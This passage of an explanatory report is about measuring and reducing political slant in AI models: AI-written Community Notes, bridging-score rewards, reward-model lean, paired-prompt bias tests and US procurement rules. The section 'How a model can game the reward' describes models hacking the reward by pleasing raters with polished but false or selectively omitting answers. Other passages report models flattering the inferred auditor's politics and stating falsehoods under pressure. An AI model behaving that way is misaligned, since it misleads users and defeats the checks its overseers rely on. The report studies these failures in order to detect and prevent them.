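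The researchers gave written instructions to existing models instead of training one on the ratings, so this was not a test of RLCF. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include sources from across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note. It skipped 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9% because there was too little evidence. Any note it wrote had to pass several automatic checks, including one by ClaimOpinion, the only part of the process that had learned from past ratings.

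Li and Bakker estimated how raters of different leanings responded, allowing for differences between individual notes and raters. Their estimates imply these average ratings:

| Raters | Human-written notes | AI-written notes | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

The AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones, a difference that may be due to chance. The gap between left and right grew from about 0.03 to 0.11. Switching to the AI writer would add about 0.05 to a reward that averaged the two sides, but almost nothing to one based on the less satisfied side. The result depends somewhat on the method. When the researchers averaged the share of "helpful" ratings per note, right-leaning raters also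 preferred the AI notes, by 73% to 67%.

The choice of sources may be part of the reason. The AI writer cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes several times as often as human writers did, and the human writers more often cited posts on X. Republicans trust national news organisations less than Democrats do, so right-leaning raters may have found the AI writer's sources less convincing. This is a guess, and other differences between the notes could also explain the result.

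### Why the raw display rates mislead

X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the timing made this comparison unfair to the AI writer. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, whereas people could write a note as soon as they saw a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes had more time to collect ratings, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings, whatever their quality.

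The difference largely disappears in comparisons between notes that had similar chances. Among notes on the same post written within an hour of each other, X displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, but only 405 notes met this condition, too few to detect a modest difference. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones.

Li and Bakker also recalculated the bridging scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. But when they compared X's original scores for pairs of notes on the same post, giving every post equal weight, the AI note scored higher 46.4% of the time, though this comparison does not correct for timing. Together, the results suggest that the AI writer was about as good as human contributors at getting notes displayed and somewhat better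 at pleasing individual raters.

### Better liked, but not clearly more accurate

Li and Bakker did not check whether the notes were true. The nearest evidence is the reasons raters gave for calling a note unhelpful or only somewhat helpful. On posts with both kinds of note, they marked 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human notes "incorrect" on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They called the AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%), but more often said they were not needed (36.6% against 25.7%). The AI writer sometimes corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims.

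The AI notes also cited sources that scored higher for factual reporting on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. Their sources averaged 3.48 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for sources in human notes. But the site had ratings for only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes. A note can also misreport a good source, so these scores are weak evidence of the notes' accuracy.

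A much larger comparison by the R Street Institute found the same pattern in raters' complaints. It covered 423,915 notes, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464. The AI notes had a clear advantage in tone, but raters gave "incorrect" as a reason in similar shares of their "not helpful" ratings, 31.9% for AI notes and 31.6% for human notes.

In the R Street data, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, which seems to contradict Li and Bakker. Part of the gap arises because 17.6% of the human notes defended the post, and X never displays such notes. AI writers could write only notes that called a post misleading. Without the notes defending posts, the human rate rises to at most 10.9%. The choice of posts probably matters too, because people can write notes on any post, while AI writers work from lists of posts that users have flagged. On the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's test,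 the display rate for human notes was also 18.0%.

By R Street's preferred measure, which leaves out notes without a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes. But the notes left out include every note that X's software blocked because its support came from one political side, and those are some of the most important failures for a developer interested in contested claims.

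R Street favours light regulation. It recommends keeping Section 230 (the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post), overriding state AI laws and avoiding European-style rules on content moderation. Evidence that a voluntary system works well supports that position. This is more a reason to question R Street's interpretation than its counts, which come from public data that anyone can check. R Street also warns that a few AI operators could introduce a consistent bias, which doesn't especially suit its case. That concern has grown since, because X's own Community Writer now produces more than half of the displayed notes.

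### How a model can game the reward

Training pushes a model towards whatever raises its score, including text that pleases raters without being true. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and warn that a more capable model could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, which would make errors harder for raters to spot.

Suppose an accurate but clumsy draft would get a bridging score of 0.40. A smoother draft with a wrong figure would get 0.55 if raters miss the error and 0 if they catch it. The smoother draft earns a higher reward on average unless raters catch the error more than 27% of the time. Most raters on X are volunteers who may spend a minute or two on a note, so they could easily miss it. Requiring the two sides to agree does not help if neither side notices the error.

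Some evidence suggests that presentation alone can raise a bridging score. De and colleagues examined 285 revisions of collaborative notes that had adopted at least one suggestion from a contributor. Formatting and editorial suggestions were associated with a rise of about 0.08 in the score, similar to the rise for suggestions that challenged the note's main claim. Whether the suggestion contained anything checkable made no clear difference. The study can't establish what caused the scores to rise, and clearer writing does help readers. But a model trained on such scores could learn that polishing a sentence raises the score as much as correcting it does.

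Li and colleagues expect that a model trained only to maximise the predicted score would quickly settle on a safe, inoffensive style. They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or that approach the research differently. This might produce more variety, but an original note can still be evasive or wrong.

The hardest problem to detect is omission, because every remaining sentence can be true. Take the claim that the 2017 US tax cut raised typical workers' pay. A full answer might state that studies found a small average gain, and that in one of them only the best-paid tenth of each firm's workers gained. A shorter answer mentions only the average gain. Suppose the two sides would rate them like this:

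| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Shorter answer | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The shorter answer leaves out the finding that matters most for typical workers, yet it scores higher under both rules, by 0.05 if the reward is the average rating and by 0.25 if it is the lower rating. A stricter agreement rule protects a panel's labels from one-sided approval, but using it as a reward can therefore increase the incentive to omit information.

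### Checks that the reward cannot see

The most important safeguard is an accuracy test that plays no part in the reward. A developer could set aside 1,000 claims that official records can settle, with equal numbers from each political side, and test the model on them at intervals during training. If the predicted bridging score keeps rising while accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, the model is learning to please raters by becoming less truthful. A fall of that size is unlikely to be chance with 1,000 claims, but it easily could be with only 100.

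The test loses value if the developer keeps choosing whichever version of the model does best on it, because choosing this way is a form of training. A second set of claims, used only once at the end, would reduce this problem. Neither set can show how the model handles claims that no record can confirm or refute, so the developer needs other checks for those.

One inexpensive test of the reward model doesn't require a trained language model. The developer takes accurate answers, changes a single figure, date or source in each, and has the reward model rate both versions. If the predicted ratings barely change, training on them will do little to discourage such errors. The developer can show the same pairs to human raters to see whether the problem is in the reward model or in the ratings it learned from.

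A developer can also build accuracy into the reward, but simply adding an accuracy score to the bridging score would let a draft make up for a falsehood by being popular. It would be safer to give no reward to any draft that fails a fact-check, and to use the bridging score only to choose between drafts that pass. The model may still learn to fool the fact-checker, so the hidden test should use different evidence and different judges.

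To detect omission, people from both parties could list the facts an adequate answer must contain. They would do this before training starts, and the developer would count how many of those facts the model still mentions afterwards. Detecting blandness requires testing whether readers can say how strong the evidence is after reading an answer. If they can't, a high approval rating is weak evidence that the answer is good.

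Li and colleagues suggest helping raters by having one AI system attack a note and another defend it, so that raters judge an argument instead of researching the note from scratch. This might expose errors that a busy volunteer would miss. The debate could also favour whichever system argues better, so a developer should first test the method on notes with known errors.

### Political leanings in the reward model

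A reward model can lean to one side even if its raters are balanced, because it starts from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. In an early experiment from 2024, Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained on largely unpolitical facts preferred left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the finding is best treated as a historical result rather than evidence about current models.

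The lean appeared even though Fulay and colleagues had removed the political content they found in the training data, so they tested whether writing style could explain it. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a model might confuse the two. They trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words, and it showed a similar lean on just one of the four datasets. That dataset was a collection of facts and falsehoods written by AI models.

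Two further results suggest that the truth data was not the main cause of the left lean. Three publicly available reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also favoured left-leaning statements. In the models that Fulay and colleagues trained, the lean usually grew with model size, although all sizes used the same data.

It is also unclear how much the test had to do with truth, because many of the paired statements mix facts with values. The left lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Evidence might justify preferring one statement about climate to another, but whether the state should execute murderers is mainly a question of values.

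Later papers offer competing explanations for the lean. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) points to the original language model, which would fit the finding that unpolitical training data did not prevent a lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual goals of making a model helpful, honest and harmless overlap with left-leaning principles. That could explain the lean in models trained on human preferences, but it fits models trained only to tell true statements from false ones less well, unless a commitment to factual accuracy itself counts as left-leaning.

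Whether a reward model seems to lean left can depend on the test. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the answers that 60 groups of Americans had given to 493 survey questions. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order. They came closest to people from the South with less formal education, a group that few people would call typically left-wing, and matched people with more extreme political views less well. At least one of these models, UltraRM, also appears in the study by Fulay and colleagues, where it favoured left-leaning statements. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may differ.

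Elle also tried to change the models' preferences by prompting them to answer as a member of a particular group. This had little effect and often made the match slightly worse. RLCF depends on predicting how different kinds of people would rate the same text. On this evidence, a developer should collect real ratings from Republicans and Democrats and train on them, rather than save money by prompting an existing reward model to judge an answer "as a Republican would". The developer should then check the predictions for each party against new ratings from people whose ratings were not used in training.

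The developer could also train several reward models on the same ratings, each starting from a different language model. If some lean left and others right on the same matched statements, the language models are probably responsible, and recruiting a better-balanced panel will not solve the problem. If all the reward models lean the same way, the cause could be the ratings or something the language models have in common. Retraining the reward models on ratings from a different balanced panel would help identify the cause.

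## Testing the model for slant and opening the process to inspection

A reward model's political lean doesn't fully determine how the finished chatbot will answer, because later training and instructions also affect its answers. The developer therefore has to test the chatbot itself for slant, a systematic tilt in its answers towards one political side. The three main tests are to send the chatbot matching requests from opposite sides, ask ordinary people which way its answers lean, and check its accuracy on facts that are awkward for each side. Each test uses a different idea of fairness, so a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another.

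### Matching requests from opposite sides

In a paired-prompt test, the developer makes the same request from two political directions, such as asking for an essay arguing for the Republican health policy and another arguing for the Democratic one. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from essays to jokes. An AI grader judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader also records refusals and whether each answer mentions opposing views.

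In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The conditions were not quite equal, because Claude ran with its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which included instructions to be balanced. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

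Later Claude models have scored about as well or better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Scores are now so close to the maximum that the test is little help in judging which of two good models is fairer.

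OpenAI instead varies the political slant of the question, asking about each of its 100 topics in five ways, from angry liberal to angry conservative. The grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In October 2025, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers strayed further from neutrality on angry liberal questions than on angry conservative ones.

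OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The test left out web search, so it could not detect a slant in the choice of sources.

### Ratings by people from both parties

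Both companies use AI models, including their own, as graders. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public instead. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared the answers and judged which way each leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school.

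In the first results, respondents rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. By a second round in late summer 2025, Grok had become the most left-leaning, as Hall reported in *AI's Political Architecture*. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five major models. People of both parties also rated answers higher in quality when respondents had judged them neutral. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant people saw, especially among Republicans.

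This is the most direct evidence of how the public sees these models, and it matters for legitimacy. Hall argues that people are unlikely to trust bias ratings from the companies whose products are being rated, and reports that AI graders often disagree with the public about which answers are slanted. But the questions were about values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and had no correct answer. A correct "no" to the question of whether the MMR vaccine causes autism could seem slanted to people who believe it does. Training a model to remove all perceived slant could therefore remove correct answers. Hall accepts this limit and says that models should state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming.

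### Accuracy on facts that are awkward for each side

A third test uses claims with settled answers. Some are true claims that are awkward for the right, such as the claim that the US federal deficit grew in the year after the 2017 tax cut. Others are true claims that are awkward for the parts of the left that oppose nuclear power, such as the claim that it has caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal. The test should also include equal numbers of false claims that flatter each side, because otherwise a model could score well by agreeing with everything.

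To avoid choosing the claims alone, a developer could ask people from each party to nominate facts they think the other side denies, and keep only those that public records or very strong studies can settle. The set has to be large, because if a model is about 90% accurate and there are 200 claims per side, a difference in accuracy between the two sides' claims of less than roughly six percentage points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 claims per side, the test could detect a difference of about three points.

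No major developer seems to publish a test quite like this for American politics, but European work comes close. *Polistemics* (2026) scored models on how well they passed on information about political parties in Germany and the Netherlands. With good information, the scores for the German parties were all between 94% and 99%. When the information was missing, vague or contradictory, the average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated party was 4.7 points for a GPT model, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen, a Chinese model. In the worst case, when Qwen had no information, it scored 28 points lower on Die Linke than on the other parties.

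Those gaps came mostly from how faithfully the models reported the information and how well they expressed uncertainty. The impartiality of their wording contributed little, so testing only tone would have missed most of the problem.

The type of error can also differ by party. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a GPT model rejected false claims about Germany's far-right AfD more firmly than false claims about other parties, whether or not it knew much about the subject. It also made more outright factual errors about left-leaning parties. Because a single accuracy figure could hide opposite faults, a developer should report, for each side, how often a model rejects true claims and how often it accepts false ones.

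### Why one model gets different results

Different tests for slant can give very different results. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, yet the public rated a Grok model from about the same time as the most left-leaning of all. These results are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty when users ask for them, and still favour abolition when someone asks what the country should do.

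Even two tests that use paired prompts can disagree. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired subjects such as gun control and gun rights, and asked models to argue for and against each. They scored the answers in two ways. Sentiment consistency measures whether the model uses similar rhetoric for both subjects, without extra caveats, moralising or scepticism for one. Helpfulness consistency measures how directly the model does what the user asked. They also ran a public test of even-handedness that resembles the helpfulness measure.

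| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Public even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on the public test but badly on sentiment consistency. They usually helped both sides but framed the two subjects differently. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long, sweeping critique of Christianity, but for Islam it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms with many qualifications.

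The name "helpfulness consistency" is slightly misleading because the grader scores each answer alone and then the scores are averaged. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would get 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both. With an average of 76%, the two sides' scores could differ by up to 47 points, so developers should publish each side's score.

Results also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to 14–43%. A matching progressive opening raised it to 85–93%.

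When asked who would pose an ordinary test question, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, and they described that person as wanting the Democratic-leaning answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard tests partly measure how models adapt to the tester. Some of the effect could have a simpler cause, since a model might treat "As a conservative Republican" as a request to answer in that role. The test also consisted mainly of opinion questions. A developer should run the accuracy test with similar statements of the asker's politics at the start of each question, because an answer about the deficit should not change with the asker's party.

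Fair treatment of both sides doesn't guarantee honesty either. The Mythos 5.1 system card reports that the model became more even-handed, but also that it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to state falsehoods that seemed to do little harm.

### Training for consistency

A developer can also train a model directly on measures like these. Phan and colleagues did so with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, using only about 1,000 prompts. They rewarded direct, thoughtful help on half of the prompts. On the other half, an AI judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer prepared on the same topic, and scored it from 1 to 5. The reward was highest for a 3, which meant the answer fell midway between the prepared ones.

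For the balance prompts, the researchers multiplied the balance reward by a second reward for helpfulness. A model rewarded only for balance could hedge everything, and one rewarded only for helpfulness could adopt whatever slant the user's request invited. Suppose an empty answer scores 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness, while a useful but slightly tilted answer scores 0.6 and 1. Adding the rewards would still give the empty answer 1, but multiplying them gives it 0 and the useful answer 0.6.

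Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than the scores of any leading model tested. The score on the public even-handedness test rose from 82% to 98%. Instructions alone did much less; when the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's even-handedness instructions, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness fell by about as much.

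One weakness of the method as a source of truthfulness feedback is that the same AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning answers and acted as the judge in training, though a different model did the final scoring. If its right-leaning answers are caricatures, the midpoint will be off-centre, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. They have not tried answers written by people, which a balanced panel could supply.

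The other weakness is that the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. Phan and colleagues intend the method only for disputed framings, not consensus positions. But if a developer applied it to the vaccine claim, the highest-rewarded answer could lie halfway between a correct statement and a false one. The developer should remove claims that strong evidence settles before training, and repeat the accuracy test afterward.

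### When a neutral rule flags one side more often

Even an unbiased test or panel may find more false claims on one side than the other. Suppose that supporters of parties A and B each make 1,000 claims, and that 100 of A's and 200 of B's are false. A rule that ignores party catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 90 of 100 | 180 of 200 |
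| True claims flagged | 45 of 900 | 40 of 800 |
| All flags | 135 | 220 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 18% |

Both parties can support a complaint with correct figures. B's supporters get 63% more flags than A's, and a third of the flags on A's claims are mistakes. Yet the procedure treats the parties equally, because a true claim is just as likely to be wrongly flagged whoever makes it, and a false claim is just as likely to go unflagged.

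To get equal outcomes, the developer would have to drop 85 of B's flags. If it picked them at random, the rule would catch only about 55% of B's false claims but still 90% of A's. A model trained on the result would learn to be more lenient toward B's false claims.

Equal procedure is the better standard for labels of truth, but the developer has to prove that it holds, and can't do so from the totals alone. If both parties made 100 false claims and the rule wrongly flagged about 14% of B's true claims instead of 5%, the totals would again be close to 135 and 220. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to test the rule on claims with known answers and measure its error rates for each party.

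Research on social media suggests that unequal outcomes are a real possibility. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mosleh and colleagues found that conservative Twitter users shared more links to low-quality news sites than liberal users did, even when politically balanced groups of lay people judged the sites' quality. A platform that penalised such links would therefore penalise more conservatives, even if it ignored users' politics.

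Renault and colleagues reached a similar result in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes* (2025). A note needs approval from raters with different viewpoints, so bias among professional fact-checkers can't explain the difference.

Critics can still object that the sample was skewed before anyone judged it. A site with a poor reputation can publish a true story, so ratings of whole sites are weak evidence about single articles. On Community Notes, contributors choose which posts to write about. Suppose each party's supporters publish 1,000 misleading posts, and contributors write notes on 200 from party A's supporters and 400 from party B's. If X displays 12% of the notes on each side, 24 of A's posts and 48 of B's will have a visible note. Even if every displayed note is correct and has support from both sides, B's supporters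 will appear to have published twice as many misleading posts as A's. The remedy is to draw posts at random from each party's accounts and have a balanced panel judge all of them.

The sources that a judge consults can skew the result too. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* reports that a chatbot restricted to conservative outlets was slightly less accurate than one restricted to liberal outlets, and attributes this partly to the sources. A developer could run its own checks with two source lists, one approved by each side, and publish every claim on which the two lists lead to different verdicts.

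### The US government as a customer

In the United States, a company can now lose a federal contract over these questions. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, turns the presidential order of July 2025 into purchasing rules. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office. The memorandum sets two principles for language models that agencies buy:

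- **Truth-seeking:** models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models should be non-partisan, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. If the planned use calls for it, they may also ask for information such as the system prompt, training steps that affect factual accuracy, and the results of bias tests such as paired prompts. The memorandum advises agencies not to demand a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Contracts must let an agency terminate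 if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The rules exempt national security systems and expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, shows how one agency did this. Its standard contract clause requires vendors to test for ideological bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and to recheck the system every year. If the department finds a serious breach, the vendor gets a set period to fix it. After that, the department can withhold payment, switch off functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or end the contract. The clause doesn't yet cover the contractors that manage and operate the department's sites, including most of its national laboratories.

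OMB's memorandum forbids developers to build in partisan judgments intentionally. The Department of Energy's clause is stricter on this point, requiring that a system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, whatever the developer intended. On a literal reading, a model that consistently rejects the vaccine claim disfavours a viewpoint. The truth-seeking principle would support the model's answer, but the clause does not establish which principle takes precedence.

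There is a reasonable case that these rules build trust. A government may decide what it buys, and the memorandum doesn't regulate private use of AI. The principles don't favour a party. The rules mostly require documents and a complaints channel, which would be useful under any administration. Buyers with large budgets can also get companies to disclose information that researchers can't obtain.

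The opposing worry is that the government becomes a partisan judge. Neither document sets a pass mark or defines a neutral answer, so agencies run by political appointees decide whether a breach has occurred. The order behind the rules is titled "Preventing Woke AI", which names only one side's bias. Hall criticises the administration for offering no guidance on how to measure ideological bias or avoid censorship. Companies may also prefer to sell everyone the same model, so an agency's view of neutrality could affect the answers private users get.

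*Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* describes Russian state-backed projects that use the language of fact-checking to endorse official accounts and dismiss others. The US rules are far from that, but if an agency can punish "bias" without publishing its test, officials could abuse that power for a similar purpose.

The disclosure rules therefore deserve more support than the power to judge answers. A finding of bias by an agency would probably convince only supporters of the party in office. The government could still require testing and publication, but let a panel that both parties help recruit choose the test claims and give the verdicts. In its letter, the Department of Energy describes its powers but reports no case in which it has used them, so it is too early to tell how even-handed enforcement will be.

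### What to publish so that opponents can check

A developer that keeps its process secret faces the same suspicion as an agency that does. With a few exceptions, developers should publish enough for a hostile reader to repeat the work.

| Publish | What an opponent can check | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for sampling claims, and the claims after rating ends | Whether the organiser singled out one side | Claims that raters have yet to judge |
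| How the organiser recruited the panel, with totals by party, age and education | Whether "balanced" is accurate | Names and rare combinations of traits |
| Each side's votes on every claim | Whether the votes support the label | Anything that links votes to a person |
| The scoring code and thresholds, dated before the ratings | Whether the same votes give the same labels | Details of fraud detection |
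| Undecided claims, with the votes | Whether one side blocks more labels | Nothing |
| Appeals, with reasons and results | Whether one side wins more reversals | Private details of the people who appeal |
| Reports by outside auditors, including criticism | Whether the developer's own results hold up | Test claims still in use |

Because X publishes its Community Notes data, outsiders have been able to measure how few election notes appear, examine the hidden notes about the Los Angeles vote count, and test other scoring rules. Much of this work is critical of X, and X's defenders can check it with the same data. A developer should also record which set of labels it used for each version of its model. Otherwise, outsiders will learn little about the model's answers from the published ratings.

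Privacy limits what a developer can release. X hides its raters' identities, which protects them but prevents researchers from checking their politics directly. Raters on a small panel are at greater risk of being identified. If a pool contains only one Republican woman in her thirties who has a doctorate and comes from a small state, a table of traits and votes could identify her. A long record of one person's ratings may also identify that person, even without a name attached.

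The scoring rule affects how serious this problem is. Rerunning X's bridging model requires data that link each person's ratings, but a rule based on each party's approval needs only totals, such as approval from 12 of 15 Democrats and 10 of 15 Republicans. The developer can publish those totals and let auditors see the individual records under a confidentiality agreement.

Openness also helps people who want to cheat. With the code and the ratings, a group can calculate how many coordinated votes it needs to change a result, as researchers have done for Community Notes. It's still safer to publish the formula, so that honest critics can find errors, and to keep the assignments private until voting ends. The developer can also publish a digital fingerprint of the claim list in advance, a short code that reveals nothing about the claims but would no longer match if anyone altered the list.

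Anyone should be able to appeal a label by submitting new evidence, and a new panel that hasn't seen the first result should decide the appeal. But the better-organised side will probably file more appeals and so win more reversals. So the developer should also send a random sample of all labels, challenged or not, to a new panel and publish how often the result changes for each side's claims.

Outside audits have begun, though they don't yet go this far. Anthropic has released its paired prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat the test. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with The Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. But if every prompt is published, any company can train its model on them and score well without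 making the model fairer. Auditors chosen by both parties could write a second set, keep it secret, and run it on the public version of the model. If the auditors disagree, they should publish both opinions.
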